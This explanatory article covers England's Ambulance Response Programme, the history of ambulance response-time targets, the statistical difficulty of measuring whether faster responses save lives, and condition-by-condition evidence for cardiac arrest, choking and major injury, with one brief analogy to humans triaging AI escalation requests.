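# England's Ambulance Response Programme and which urgent requests gain from speed

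## The eight-minute rule and the question it left unanswered

The Ambulance Response Programme (ARP) tested and redesigned how ambulance services in England assess, sort and time emergency calls. NHS England, the national body in charge of the health service, ran it from 2015 to 2017. Until then, services had a target of getting an emergency responder to three out of four of the most serious calls within eight minutes. By 2017, about half of all calls counted as serious enough for the target, and almost every service was missing it. That year, four new categories, each with its own response standard, replaced the target. They still apply under NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025).

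The medical case for the change was that very fast arrival clearly helps patients in cardiac arrest, whose hearts have stopped pumping, but researchers had found little sign that it affects survival in other emergencies. A service could meet the eight-minute target for years without anyone asking which patients a faster ambulance helps, or by how much.

### From a 999 call to an ambulance at the door

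A person who dials 999 first speaks to an operator at BT, the telephone company, who asks which emergency service they want and puts the call through to the local ambulance trust. About ten of these regional NHS organisations answer the calls and send the vehicles. Call connect is the moment BT first tries to put the call through to the trust's control room. In NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026), the rulebook for timing responses, call connect is T0 and the moment a call handler picks up is T1. Trusts should keep the gap between them to an average of ten seconds.

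Call handlers need the location early because the line may drop. The South East Coast Ambulance Service (SECAmb)'s *EOC Call Handling Procedure* (2026) describes how the control room finds it. For a landline, the billing address appears on the call handler's screen. A modern mobile phone sends its position. At first the handler may see only a circle about 3,000 metres in radius, which can shrink to about five metres in around 25 seconds. Even when an address appears automatically, the handler asks the caller to repeat it in full.

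According to *what happens when you call 999*, a page for the public from West Midlands Ambulance Service, its call handlers first ask whether the patient is breathing, whether the patient is conscious and what the reason for the call is, and only then take the address and telephone number. The Nature of Call step consists of opening questions like these and a list of broad problems from which the handler picks one. It is meant to identify life-threatening calls before the full assessment begins.

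For the full assessment, the handler, who is not a clinician, asks questions shown on a screen and enters the answers until the software produces a code. Trusts use one of two systems for this, NHS Pathways or the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System (AMPDS). The code determines the call's category, and each category has its own rules about how soon help should arrive.

A dispatcher then allocates a vehicle, though this can happen before the call has a code. According to the National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017), a vehicle can set off once the control room has confirmed the address, and the dispatcher can call it back if another gets there first or if further questions show that the patient does not need it. (The National Audit Office scrutinises public spending for Parliament.) The vehicle may be a conveying vehicle, which can take the patient to hospital, or a car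 or motorbike with a single paramedic, who can start treatment but usually cannot transport the patient.

Many ambulance calls end without a trip to hospital, and some without a visit. In 2015-16 the English ambulance trusts took 10.7 million calls and transfers from NHS 111, the non-emergency number. They attended 6.6 million incidents in person and dealt with 38% of those without taking the patient to hospital.

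A response time is the interval between a clock start and a clock stop, and officials choose both. In April 2008 the Department of Health moved the clock start earlier, to the moment the call connected. Trusts then had to arrive 90 seconds sooner on average to record the same response time, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011). Trusts also answered calls much faster. In London, 95% of calls were answered within five seconds, up from 40% five years earlier. The eight-minute target was therefore more demanding in 2010 than in 2005.

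### The standards from 1974 to 2017

National standards date from 1974, when the NHS took over ambulance services from local authorities and found that their standards for response times differed for no good reason. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how an operational research study then produced the ORCON standards, which treated all emergency calls alike. In metropolitan areas, ambulances were expected to reach half of these calls within seven minutes and 95% within 14. Elsewhere, the limits were eight and 20 minutes.

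These were recommendations, and a review in 1990 led to new ones. According to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, a health minister told the Commons in January 1991 that urban standards had become slightly looser because traffic was denser, and rural standards slightly tighter because the roads had improved. London's standard went from seven minutes to eight. By November 1996, every service in England had the same first standard, which was to reach half of all emergency calls within eight minutes (Hansard, 1996). Neither of the minister's reasons for the revision concerned how a longer or shorter wait affects patients.

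A further review in 1996 introduced prioritisation, which required trusts to sort emergency calls into category A (possibly an immediate threat to life), category B (serious, but no immediate threat to life) and category C (neither). For category A, the government set the target that dominated the next sixteen years, which was to reach 75% of calls within eight minutes by March 2001. For the rest, trusts had to reach 95% within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 in rural ones. Bevan and Hamblin found that three of 32 trusts met the category A target in 2000-01. Four years later, 26 of 31 reported meeting it, though some had been altering their records.

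By this time the eight-minute target had a medical justification. In a written answer of May 2004 (Hansard, 2004), a health minister cited the national plan for coronary heart disease, under which patients with a suspected heart attack or cardiac arrest should get advanced life support within eight minutes. The official rationale, quoted by Bevan and Hamblin, was that meeting the target could save as many as 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 with acute heart attacks. But eight minutes had been the figure for services outside the big cities since 1974, so the cardiac argument was supporting a number already in use. The argument also applied only to heart patients, while category A was much broader and included, for instance, people with severe breathing problems and people who had fainted and were not alert.

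Call handlers and their software also erred on the side of caution. In 2011 the National Audit Office reported that trusts were putting 29% of calls into category A, although research suggested that only about 10% of calls involved a threat to life.

The government abolished category B in April 2011. It split category A into Red 1 and Red 2 on 1 June 2012, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2014). All other calls were Green. The table shows the scheme in its final form, with each category's share of calls taken from NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme*, a letter of 13 July 2017 from its medical director, Sir Bruce Keogh, to the health secretary.

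| Category | Typical problems | Share of calls | National standard | Clock start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | Cardiac arrest, blocked airway | 3% | 75% within 8 minutes | Call connect |
| Red 2 | Stroke, heart attack, fits | 47% | 75% within 8 minutes | Earliest of: handler identifies the problem; vehicle dispatched; 60 seconds after call connect |
| Green | No apparent threat to life | 50% | None | Same as Red 2 |

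The clock stopped when the first responder sent by the trust arrived, whatever vehicle they used. Red calls also had a second standard. If the patient needed transport, a vehicle able to provide it should arrive within 19 minutes in 95% of cases.

A March 2017 paper for NHS England's board (NHS England, 2017) put the Red share at about 45% of activity, while the National Audit Office reported a rise from 41% in 2011-12 to 51% in 2015-16. Trusts were therefore trying to reach roughly half of their patients in eight minutes while demand grew. Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2*, report that 999 calls rose from 4 million a year in 1994/5 to 9 million in 2014/15. Journeys to hospital rose by only 40% over the same period because crews and call centres were resolving far more cases on the spot or by telephone.

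Ambulance trusts increasingly missed the targets. In 2012-13, five trusts met the Red 1 target and nine met the Red 2 target. By 2015-16, West Midlands was the only trust that met either. Nationally, 72.5% of Red 1 calls got a response within eight minutes that year, close to the 75% target, but the trend was downward.

Green patients had no national standard. Trusts agreed and reported on targets locally, where the public could not easily see the results. The March 2017 paper describes increasingly long waits for some of these patients, many of them elderly and frail. Keogh told the health secretary that in some trusts Green response times had doubled in two years.

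### Severity and time-sensitivity

Red and Green divided calls by how severe the patient's condition appeared to be. The eight-minute target for Red calls was therefore based on apparent severity rather than on whether the patient would benefit from a vehicle arriving that quickly. The National Audit Office concluded in 2017 that most Red 2 patients got no clinical benefit from an arrival within eight minutes.

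The target needed a measure of time-sensitivity, which is how much the outcome worsens for each extra minute of waiting. A delay curve shows how this differs from severity. It plots the patient's expected outcome, on a scale from 0 for death to 100 for full recovery, against waiting time. Severity is how low the curve lies, and time-sensitivity is how steeply it falls. If V(t) is the expected outcome when help arrives after t minutes, then arriving at five minutes instead of eight improves the expected outcome by V(5) − V(8). That difference can be close to zero even when the patient is desperately ill.

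This example uses three invented patients and invented numbers. Daniel has collapsed and is not breathing. His expected outcome would be 40 points with instant help, but it falls by four points a minute and reaches zero at ten minutes. Ruth has advanced heart failure that has worsened over the past week. Her expected outcome starts at 30 points and falls by only one point every 20 minutes. Tom has sprained his wrist.

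| Help arrives after | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel (severe, steep) | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth (severe, flat) | 29.75 | 29.6 | 29 | 27 |
| Tom (mild, flat) | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

Suppose Daniel and Ruth call at the same moment, and the dispatcher has one vehicle five minutes from both of them and another eight minutes away. Their two outcomes add up to 49.6 if the nearer vehicle goes to Daniel and 37.75 if it goes to Ruth. Daniel would be a Red 1 call and Ruth could well be a Red 2, so under the old rules either choice scores two arrivals out of two within eight minutes. The performance figures would not show the difference of almost 12 points.

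A patient whose curve looks flat over minutes can still lose a lot over hours, which is why waits need an upper limit. Ruth loses 12 points if she waits four hours, the same as Daniel loses between the fifth minute and the eighth. Daniel's curve is flat too after ten minutes, because he has nothing left to lose, so reaching him in 12 minutes instead of 15 achieves nothing, however severe his condition.

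How much a patient gains from a faster response depends on which outcome is measured. An old man on a cold floor with a broken hip may have much the same chance of survival after one hour as after ten minutes, but he is in pain for every extra minute he waits. The effect of speed can't be observed in a single patient, who has only one response time and one outcome. A call handler can hear that someone is gravely ill, but only research on many patients can show whether a response in eight minutes would help that person more than one in 18.

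The ARP was an attempt to rebuild the service around that distinction. Keogh commissioned it in 2015 (NHS England, *New ambulance service standards announced*, 2017). Professors Jonathan Benger and Keith Willett led it, and Turner and colleagues at the University of Sheffield evaluated it independently. The first pilots began in London and the South West in February 2015, trials of new categories followed in three services from April 2016, and in July 2017 Keogh recommended the new system for all of England. The programme had three parts: more time to assess all but the most urgent calls before sending a vehicle, new call categories, and revised measures of how well the services perform.

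People who supervise AI systems face a similar queue. An AI agent working on a company's files may ask for approval before it deletes some of them, or a monitoring program may flag something the agent has already done. An AI escalation is any such request or alert sent to a human by an AI system or the software monitoring it. In both queues, deciding what to respond to first requires knowing what a faster human response would change. The seriousness of an escalation does not settle this order alone, just as seriousness alone did not settle whether Daniel or Ruth should get the nearer ambulance.

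## Measuring whether a faster response changes the outcome

Each patient has only one response time, so researchers have to compare patients who waited for different lengths of time. The comparison is fair only if those who got help quickly were about as ill as those who waited. Usually they weren't, because dispatchers try to reach the sickest patients first. A trial that delayed ambulances at random would avoid this problem, but it would be hard to justify to the patients, so researchers mostly use records of ordinary calls.

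### Why speed can look harmful

In an example with invented numbers, a service attends 4,000 patients, half of them critically ill. An ambulance that arrives within eight minutes cuts a critically ill patient's risk of death from 25% to 20%. It makes no difference to the others, 1% of whom die either way.

| | Ambulance within 8 minutes | Ambulance after 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill | 320 of 1,600 die (20%) | 100 of 400 die (25%) |
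| Less ill | 4 of 400 die (1%) | 16 of 1,600 die (1%) |
| All patients | 324 of 2,000 die (16.2%) | 116 of 2,000 die (5.8%) |

In this table, a fast ambulance helps the critically ill and harms nobody, but a researcher who had only the bottom row would conclude that it nearly triples the risk of death. This is confounding by severity, because how ill patients are affects both how soon the ambulance comes and whether they die. If dispatchers had been worse at picking out the sickest patients, so that ambulances reached 1,116 of the critically ill and 884 of the others within eight minutes, 11.6% of patients would have died in each column and speed would have looked useless.

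Real records can look much like the invented ones. *Association between total prehospital time and early mortality in patients with severe torso trauma* (2026) gives early death rates for badly injured patients at one city hospital. Of those who took 16 to 30 minutes in total to reach hospital, 9.8% died early. The rate was 6.4% for 31 to 45 minutes and 2.5% for 46 to 60, and nobody who took longer than an hour died early. But the patients who arrived soonest also needed emergency treatment, such as massive blood transfusion, more often, so these figures don't show that slower ambulances save lives. *Prehospital transport prioritization and time-varying selection bias in traffic-related multi-patient incidents* (2026), which covers 143,130 people in Japanese road accidents, addresses the same problem. Crews send the worst injured off first, so the first ambulance to leave tends to carry the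 people in most danger.

The usual remedy is adjustment, which means comparing patients with similar recorded characteristics. Among the critically ill patients in the table, the death rate is five percentage points lower with a fast ambulance, while speed makes no difference to the death rate among the rest. If all 4,000 had received a fast ambulance, 420 would have died, against 520 if all had waited longer. A fast response therefore lowers the death rate by 2.5 percentage points on average. Researchers generally adjust using logistic regression, which can handle many characteristics at once. It gives an odds ratio, which is the odds of death in one group divided by the odds in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

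Statistical adjustment can only account for differences between patients that were recorded. Mills, Aasbjerg and colleagues (2019), in *Prehospital time and mortality in patients requiring a highest priority emergency medical response*, studied 18,709 patients in northern Denmark whom crews drove to hospital with lights and sirens. After adjusting for age, sex and other illnesses, they found no overall relation between the time from dispatch to hospital and death within a day. But among patients with suspected heart conditions, those who reached hospital more than an hour after dispatch had 39% lower odds of dying than those who arrived within half an hour.

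An hour's delay does not itself protect heart patients. Crews may have hurried with the patients who looked worst, and adjusting for age, sex and medical history would not account for that. The region's ambulances also had to take patients with one type of heart attack to specialist centres, so some of the longer journeys may have ended in better treatment. If the adjustment left enough bias to make delay look protective for heart patients, then finding no relation among the other patients is weak evidence that delay was harmless to them.

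### The studies behind the ARP's case

To argue for change, Turner and colleagues cited a few studies that compared deaths among patients reached within a response-time limit with deaths among those reached later. The most detailed is Pons, Haukoos and colleagues (2005), *Paramedic Response Time: Does It Affect Patient Survival?*, which covers patients whom paramedics took to one Denver hospital in 1998. Of 34,111 emergency calls, 11,078 ended at that hospital, and 9,559 of those patients had complete enough records to use. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, severity of illness, time at the scene and time on the road to hospital.

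They found no benefit from arriving within eight minutes. The odds ratio was 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.80 to 1.42. They also found no trend when they treated time as continuous. With a four-minute cutoff, however, patients with the faster response had 30% lower odds of dying (interval 5% to 48% lower). The gain was among patients at intermediate or high risk of death. Medical patients who were not in cardiac arrest had no survival benefit, according to a summary of the study in slides from NASEMSO (2013), the association of American state ambulance officials.

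The British evidence came from a 2006 study by Turner and others of 12,319 patients whose emergencies seemed life-threatening. After adjusting for a range of patient and service characteristics, they found no difference in mortality when the response took longer than eight minutes.

Blackwell and colleagues (2009) tested a looser limit of 10 minutes 59 seconds, again in the United States. They used the 2004 records of a metropolitan county with 750,000 people and compared patients with life-threatening conditions whose ambulance had missed the limit with others whose ambulance had met it. They found no significant difference in survival. (The ARP evaluation prints the limit as 10.59 minutes, which as a decimal would be about 10 minutes 35 seconds.)

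An earlier study by Blackwell and Kaufman (2002), *Response time effectiveness*, examined 5,424 emergency transports over six months in a county with the same 10:59 standard. Mortality was 0.51% when the response took under five minutes and 1.58% when it took longer, and beyond five minutes the risk hardly changed with further delay. The comparison did not adjust for other factors, and Blackwell and Kaufman warned that something other than time might explain the difference. It also depends on only 71 deaths, and the percentages imply that about seven of those patients had an ambulance in under five minutes.

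The four studies agree fairly well. None found that patients did worse once the wait passed eight or eleven minutes, and the two that looked at very short waits found fewer deaths when the wait was under four or five minutes. This fits a pattern in which survival falls steeply at first and then levels off as the wait grows, at least for some patients. Differences in severity probably bias the studies against finding a benefit from speed, since the sickest patients tend to get the quickest ambulances. A benefit found despite this bias therefore deserves more weight than a finding of no difference, which the bias could have produced.

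The studies by Pons and colleagues and by Blackwell and Kaufman may understate the value of speed for another reason. Both counted only patients whom crews took to hospital, so a person who died at home while waiting never entered the data. In the Danish region, 1,948 of the 93,167 people for whom the control room sent a top-priority ambulance (2.1%) were dead before it arrived. Slower ambulances could add to that number without changing the death rate among patients who reached hospital.

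### Delays with an outside cause

Some researchers have looked instead for delays whose cause is unrelated to how ill the patient is. Economists call such a cause an instrumental variable. It must also have no effect on survival except by changing how soon the ambulance comes.

Suppose half of the 4,000 invented patients live near the ambulance station and half live far away, with the same mix of illness in both groups.

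| | Near the station | Far from the station |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ambulance within 8 minutes | 1,200 (60%) | 800 (40%) |
| Deaths | 215 (10.75%) | 225 (11.25%) |

The estimate is the difference in death rates divided by the difference in the share of fast responses:

(10.75 − 11.25) ÷ (0.60 − 0.40) = −2.5 percentage points

Near the station, 400 more patients get a fast ambulance and ten fewer die. With this method, the researcher can get the right answer without knowing which patients were critically ill.

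This method has two limitations. First, a difference of ten deaths in 440 could easily be due to chance, and a study would need roughly 120,000 patients like these to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Second, the estimate applies only to patients for whom distance decided whether the ambulance was fast. If dispatchers always get an ambulance to an obvious cardiac arrest within eight minutes, whatever the distance, the estimate doesn't cover those patients.

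Wilde (2013), in *Do Emergency Medical System Response Times Matter for Health Outcomes?*, applied the method to emergency calls in Utah, using the distance from the incident to the headquarters of the nearest ambulance agency as the instrument. Response times affected mortality and the likelihood of admission to hospital, but not what happened to patients once they were there. Wilde argues that these results differ from those in the medical literature because earlier researchers had not accounted for the link between severity and response time.

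Wilde's result depends on people near an ambulance base being as healthy as people far away, which is not a safe assumption about distance in general. *Emergency general surgery: impact of distance and rurality on mortality* reports that patients who lived more than 15.2 km from hospital had 17% lower odds of dying there than patients who lived within 2.9 km. Distance is unlikely to have protected them. People in the countryside may be healthier in ways the records miss, or the sickest may have died before admission. Hospital closures allow a cleaner comparison because they lengthen the journey for people who have not moved. *A Matter of Life and Death?* (Avdic) used closures in Sweden to study heart attacks, and *The impact of budget cuts on individual patient health* (Ghislandi, Renner and Varghese, 2025) did the same for Italy. But a closure can also crowd the remaining hospitals, so its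 effect may not come from distance alone.

Weather is another possible instrument. In a doctoral thesis, Elena Lucchese used hourly rainfall, since rain slows ambulances down. *It Could Be Worse...It Could Be Raining*, which has the same design, estimates that one extra minute raises the risk of death by 0.7 percentage points. That is a very large effect. In Blackwell and Kaufman's county, only 1.3% of transported patients died, so two extra minutes would have roughly doubled the death rate. The patients in the rainfall study may have been much sicker. Rain may also do more than slow the ambulance, for example by causing worse road accidents or discouraging people with minor complaints from calling. In that case, the estimate would include deaths that the delay did not cause.

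Where a service parks its vehicles can also change response times. *Does temporary location of ambulances ("fluid deployment") affect response times and patient outcome?* compared ambulances at temporary standby points with the rest of the fleet. Those at standby points arrived two minutes sooner, and 1.5% of their patients were dead on arrival of the crew, against 2.3% for the other ambulances. This study did count people who died while waiting. However, it did not assign patients at random, and the neighbourhoods around the standby points may have differed from the others.

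The largest recent study is an English one, a discussion paper by the economists Sayli, Nicoletti and Moscelli, which the University of York's *NHS patients more likely to die when ambulance crews off sick* (2026) summarises. They linked staffing records to more than 11 million ambulance journeys to emergency departments between 2013 and 2018. They compared patients at the same hospital whose ambulances came from stations with different levels of unexpected crew sickness. When unexpected sickness was higher than usual, deaths within 24 hours of reaching hospital rose by 0.78%, or about eight extra deaths for every thousand. Planned absences, such as annual leave, had no comparable effect.

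The result for planned leave is a useful check. Managers can arrange cover for a holiday but not for a crew member who rings in sick that morning, so only sickness should harm patients. Flu could still confound the comparison, because an outbreak can affect a station's crews and its patients in the same week. Comparing patients within one hospital removes much of this problem, but not the effect of an outbreak confined to one station's area. A shortage of crews may also affect care as well as delay the ambulance, because the remaining staff may be tired or working with unfamiliar partners. The study is therefore good evidence that ambulance staffing affects survival, but it can't show how much each minute of delay changes survival.

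### From "no difference found" to "no benefit"

A study that finds no difference is evidence of no benefit only if it would probably have detected a benefit that existed. Few ambulance patients die, so detecting a reduction in deaths takes a very large study. Suppose 1.5% of patients die after a slow response and a faster one would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A study would need about 98,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and Blackwell and Kaufman's study had 5,424 patients in total.

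In the Denver study by Pons and colleagues, the confidence interval for the odds ratio extends down to 0.80, so the data are compatible with 20% lower odds of death for patients whose ambulance came within eight minutes, but also with higher odds. The study gives good reason to doubt that arriving within eight minutes makes a very large difference to survival, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

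Mortality figures leave out other gains from a quicker ambulance, such as less time in pain. Even within one set of records, the answer can depend on which outcome is measured, which is why *Does Every Minute Really Count?* (2022), a study of French data, estimates the effects on death and severe injury separately.

An average across all patients can hide a large benefit to a few. For example, 100 of 10,000 emergency patients might be in cardiac arrest. If a faster response raised the number of survivors among those 100 from eight to 12 and did nothing for the other 9,900, survival in cardiac arrest would go up by half, but the overall death rate would fall by only 0.04 percentage points. No study of 10,000 patients could distinguish that fall from chance. The English sickness study found this kind of unevenness, with older people, those with the most serious conditions and patients in busy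 winter periods suffering most from the staff shortages.

Turner and colleagues wrote in 2017 that none of the available evidence had shown a link between shorter response times and lower mortality, either across all emergency patients or in life-threatening conditions other than cardiac arrest. This was too strong a claim about the whole literature. Wilde had reported such a link across all patients in 2013, and Pons and colleagues had found one for response times below four minutes, which Turner and colleagues mention. Researchers had neither shown nor ruled out a benefit at eight minutes.

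Hurrying to every patient just in case has drawbacks. Hansen, Rehn and colleagues (2023), in an abstract for the *Oslo HEMS Conference 2023*, point out that driving fast and breaking traffic rules endangers patients, crews and other road users. A vehicle that rushes to one patient is also unavailable to the next.

The ARP was aimed at a target that gave half of all callers the same claim to an ambulance within eight minutes. That target would be a poor one even if Wilde is right, so the case for the ARP did not require showing that speed is useless outside cardiac arrest. An average benefit across all calls could come entirely from a few patients whose outcomes worsen quickly with delay. To decide who should get the nearest vehicle, a dispatcher needs to know which patients those are, so researchers have to study each condition separately.

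## Which conditions gain from a faster ambulance

The value of a fast response depends on what the crew can do on arrival and how quickly delay makes that treatment less effective. For some conditions, the crew can give the most important treatment themselves, but other patients need a hospital for it, so they are still waiting after the first paramedic arrives.

### Cardiac arrest

When the heart stops pumping, the brain gets no fresh oxygen and lasting damage begins within minutes. Chest compressions produce perhaps a quarter to a third of normal blood flow, according to *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* (Cho and Sohn, 2026). Compressions can keep the patient alive for a while, but they rarely restart the heart.

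In some patients the heart is still quivering, which doctors call ventricular fibrillation. A shock from a defibrillator can end the quivering and let a normal beat return. Without a shock, the heart's electrical activity dies away and a defibrillator can no longer help. Even before then, delay makes a shock less likely to work. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* covers 3,723 patients in an Amsterdam registry. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of those who received it within six minutes of the emergency call, and in 75% of those who waited much longer.

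Few ambulance calls are for cardiac arrest. Turner and colleagues counted 4,913 cardiac arrests among 845,350 calls to four English ambulance services between October 2015 and March 2016, or 0.6%.

Turner and colleagues also write that survival in cardiac arrest increases by 24% for each minute cut from the response time. In the research they cite, 24% is the estimated increase in the odds of survival, which are the number of patients who live divided by the number who die. The increase in the odds is close to the increase in the survival rate when few patients survive. If survival is 7.9%, the national rate that Turner and colleagues use, a 24% rise in the odds takes it to 9.6%, an increase of 22%.

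The figure's imprecision is a bigger problem, as its 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 48%. The estimate comes from 1,054 cardiac arrests that began before the crew arrived, in four English ambulance services between 1996 and 2001, and only 19 of those patients survived.

More recent research gives smaller effects. *Do differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest* (Majewski, Ball and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,130 cardiac arrests in Western Australia that a bystander or an ambulance crew witnessed. *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention* (Goto, Funada and Goto, 2018) uses records of 553,426 arrests in Japan. *Geospatial mapping of disparities in out-of-hospital cardiac arrests* gives a third estimate, from the Swiss canton of Fribourg.

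The table applies each estimate to the same hypothetical service, where 10% of patients survive if the ambulance takes eight minutes. The last column shows the percentage who would survive if it took five.

| Where and when | Fall in the odds of survival per extra minute (95% interval) | Survival with a five-minute response (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1996–2001 | 19% (4% to 32%) | 17.5% (11.1% to 26.5%) |
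| Western Australia, 2018–2021 | 8% (5% to 12%) | 12.5% (11.5% to 14.0%) |
| Japan, 2010–2014 | 9% (9% to 10%) | 12.8% (12.8% to 13.2%) |
| Fribourg, 2018–2022 | 11% (5% to 18%) | 13.6% (11.5% to 16.8%) |

The newer estimates imply that arriving three minutes sooner saves two to four more patients in every hundred. The old English estimate implies seven or eight, though its confidence interval includes the newer ones. The newer estimates are the better guide because they are based on far more survivors.

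All four estimates assume that each extra minute reduces the odds by the same proportion, which is unlikely to hold for long waits. *Urban-rural disparities in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest outcomes* found that in Hungary the odds of survival were 25% lower when the ambulance took eight to 15 minutes than when it took eight or less. Beyond 15 minutes they were 31% lower, so most of the loss had happened by then.

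Differences between patients can distort even this research. *Longer collapse-to-first-medical-contact interval is independently associated with ROSC in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* reports that patients who waited longer were more likely to regain a pulse. Its title describes this result as paradoxical and possibly due to a difference in the mix of cases. But the large registries agree in linking shorter waits to better outcomes, and there is a good biological reason to expect this. The case that minutes matter is stronger for cardiac arrest than for any other common emergency.

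### How bystanders change the curve

The most urgent treatments for cardiac arrest, chest compressions and defibrillation, do not require a paramedic. Anyone can do chest compressions, and public defibrillators give spoken instructions.

In Western Australia, when a bystander saw the collapse, 17.5% of patients survived for 30 days if a bystander started cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR, or chest compressions with or without rescue breaths), compared with 5.0% if nobody did. The ambulance typically took between nine and ten minutes in both groups, so its speed can't explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from where people collapsed, because 26% of the patients who received CPR were in a public place, compared with 9% of the others.

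Among patients whose hearts stopped in front of an ambulance crew, 27.3% survived. Majewski and colleagues tested whether these patients survived more often because they waited less time for professional help. After adjusting for response time and for differences between patients, they found that people who received bystander CPR still had 44% lower odds of survival than those whose hearts stopped in front of a crew.

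Recorded response times leave out part of the wait, which may account for some of that difference. A crew that parks outside a tower block after seven minutes may still be several minutes from the patient. *Shortening Time to Arrival in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes the no-flow interval, which runs from the collapse to the first chest compression and so includes the time a crew takes to get from the kerb to the patient and begin work. It cites an estimate that each minute without compressions lowers the chance of a good neurological outcome by about 13%.

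In the Japanese data, Goto and colleagues found that bystander CPR improved the odds of being alive without serious brain damage after a month when the ambulance took up to 11 minutes. Bystander defibrillation improved them when it took up to 13 minutes. They found no statistically significant benefit beyond those times.

The benefit of bystander help fades gradually rather than stopping at these limits. With a 14-minute response, estimated one-month survival was 2.3% after bystander defibrillation and 1.6% without any bystander help, but the plausible range for the first figure was 0.7% to 5.6%. Few patients in the data had both a bystander's shock and a very slow ambulance. The safer conclusion is that bystander help raises survival considerably when the ambulance arrives within about ten minutes, and that with longer delays survival falls towards the level for patients who had no help.

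Several ambulance services now use phone apps to alert trained volunteers near a cardiac arrest. *Smartphone‐activated volunteer responders and survival to discharge after out‐of‐hospital cardiac arrests* reports that in Victoria, Australia, the odds of survival were 37% higher when a volunteer arrived before the ambulance than when none came (interval 2% to 85%). The odds that someone other than the ambulance crew used a defibrillator were 16 times as high.

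A defibrillator at the scene can save more time than any realistic improvement in driving. According to *The impact of public access defibrillation on outcomes for children*, the typical time from the emergency call to the first shock in Victoria was 5.1 minutes for children shocked with a public defibrillator and 11.0 minutes for those shocked by an ambulance crew. Only 23 children were in the public defibrillator group.

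In England, bystanders gave CPR in 72.6% of cardiac arrests in 2024 but used a defibrillator in only 9.0% (Smith, Skellett and colleagues, 2025, *Epidemiology of cardiac arrest Guidelines*). Most people collapse at home, where there is rarely a defibrillator. Bystanders used one in about 34% of the arrests covered by *Epidemiology and outcomes of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests at sport and recreational events*.

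*Spotlight on Research* summarises Swedish research showing that ambulance response times for cardiac arrest doubled over 30 years while survival rose substantially. At any given time, patients who waited longer still did worse, so other improvements, probably including more bystander CPR, must have outweighed the effect of slower ambulances.

The English researchers behind the 24% figure also estimated that cutting the average response time by one minute across England and Wales would have cost about £54 million a year and saved 149 more people in cardiac arrest. Each survivor would have gained the equivalent of 3.7 years in good health, at a cost of about £97,000 per healthy year. The NHS normally pays no more than £20,000 to £30,000. Survival rates and costs have changed since then, but the calculation shows why a service would want to identify cardiac arrests and send help to them first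 rather than speed up every response, even though these patients' chances fall steeply with delay.

### Choking and other failures of breathing

A person with a completely blocked airway has enough oxygen for only a few minutes. They lose consciousness, and then their heart stops. Back blows and abdominal thrusts may clear the blockage, and a paramedic can look into the throat and remove an object with forceps. Once the airway is clear, a patient who has not been without oxygen for long may recover quickly.

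Much of the chance of surviving choking is already lost by the time an ambulance could arrive. In the South West of England, 18 people whose calls came in as choking had a cardiac arrest during 13 months of the ARP pilot, and crews restored a pulse in none of them. With so few patients, a true success rate of 10% would produce no successes about one time in seven. Nobody has reliably measured how much survival falls with each minute of choking. The case for a very fast response depends on the physiology, which is clear enough that waiting for better data would be unreasonable.

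Severe allergic reactions can close the airway too, and crews treat them with an injection of adrenaline. In Pumphrey's 2000 study of fatal reactions in Britain, the patient's breathing or heart typically stopped after 30 minutes for food, 15 minutes for an insect sting and five minutes for a drug given during medical treatment. The study covered only people who died, so most reactions are slower or milder. An ambulance that comes in 12 minutes may be in time for many food reactions, but people at risk carry their own adrenaline because they can't count on help arriving in time.

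Calls about breathing difficulty cover a far wider group, including people with severe asthma who could stop breathing soon and people whose chronic lung disease has been getting worse for days. Turner and colleagues counted 240 cardiac arrests (0.3%) among 91,136 calls that handlers classified as breathing problems. An eight-minute response to all of them would have included a few hundred patients whose outcomes worsen quickly with delay and tens of thousands whose outcomes worsen more slowly.

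### Major injury and bleeding

Someone bleeding from a large artery in the leg can die within minutes, and firm pressure or a tourniquet can stop the blood loss. For bleeding inside the chest or abdomen, a crew can give oxygen, fluids and drugs, but only a surgeon or specialist radiologist can close the vessel, so the total time from injury to that treatment matters most. In other cases, such as a broken ankle, a delay causes pain but does not endanger life.

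Research that combines all these patients has usually found that a faster first response makes little difference. Turner and colleagues cite a 2002 American study by Pons and Markovchick, which found no relation between response time and survival among injured patients after adjusting for other factors.

Wu, Yiang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of on-scene time and prehospital interventions on inhospital mortality*, reached the same conclusion with 13,533 patients at four hospitals in Taiwan. The odds of death changed by a factor of 0.99 for each extra minute before the crew arrived (interval 0.97 to 1.01). Given that interval, a ten-minute delay might raise the odds of death by about 10%, but probably not much more.

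Road-crash studies, by contrast, link faster responses to fewer deaths. *Prehospital Care Post-Road-Crash* (Cuthbertson and Drummond, 2025) reviewed 89 papers. One, on more than 1,400 road accidents in Spain, linked a ten-minute reduction in response time to a one-third lower probability of death. Another found more deaths with slower responses in both towns and the countryside.

The estimates probably disagree partly because Wu and colleagues, like the Denver researchers, left out anyone who died before reaching hospital. Crash records can include those deaths, but ambulances also tend to take longer to reach remote, fast roads, where collisions are worse. The Spanish estimate is therefore probably too high for injured patients in general, and the Taiwanese estimate is probably too low for those closest to death.

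The crew's treatment may matter more than its arrival time. In Taiwan, patients whose wounds the crew packed or compressed had 46% lower odds of dying (interval 20% to 64%). Some of that difference may arise because wounds a crew can press on are often less dangerous than bleeding deep in the body.

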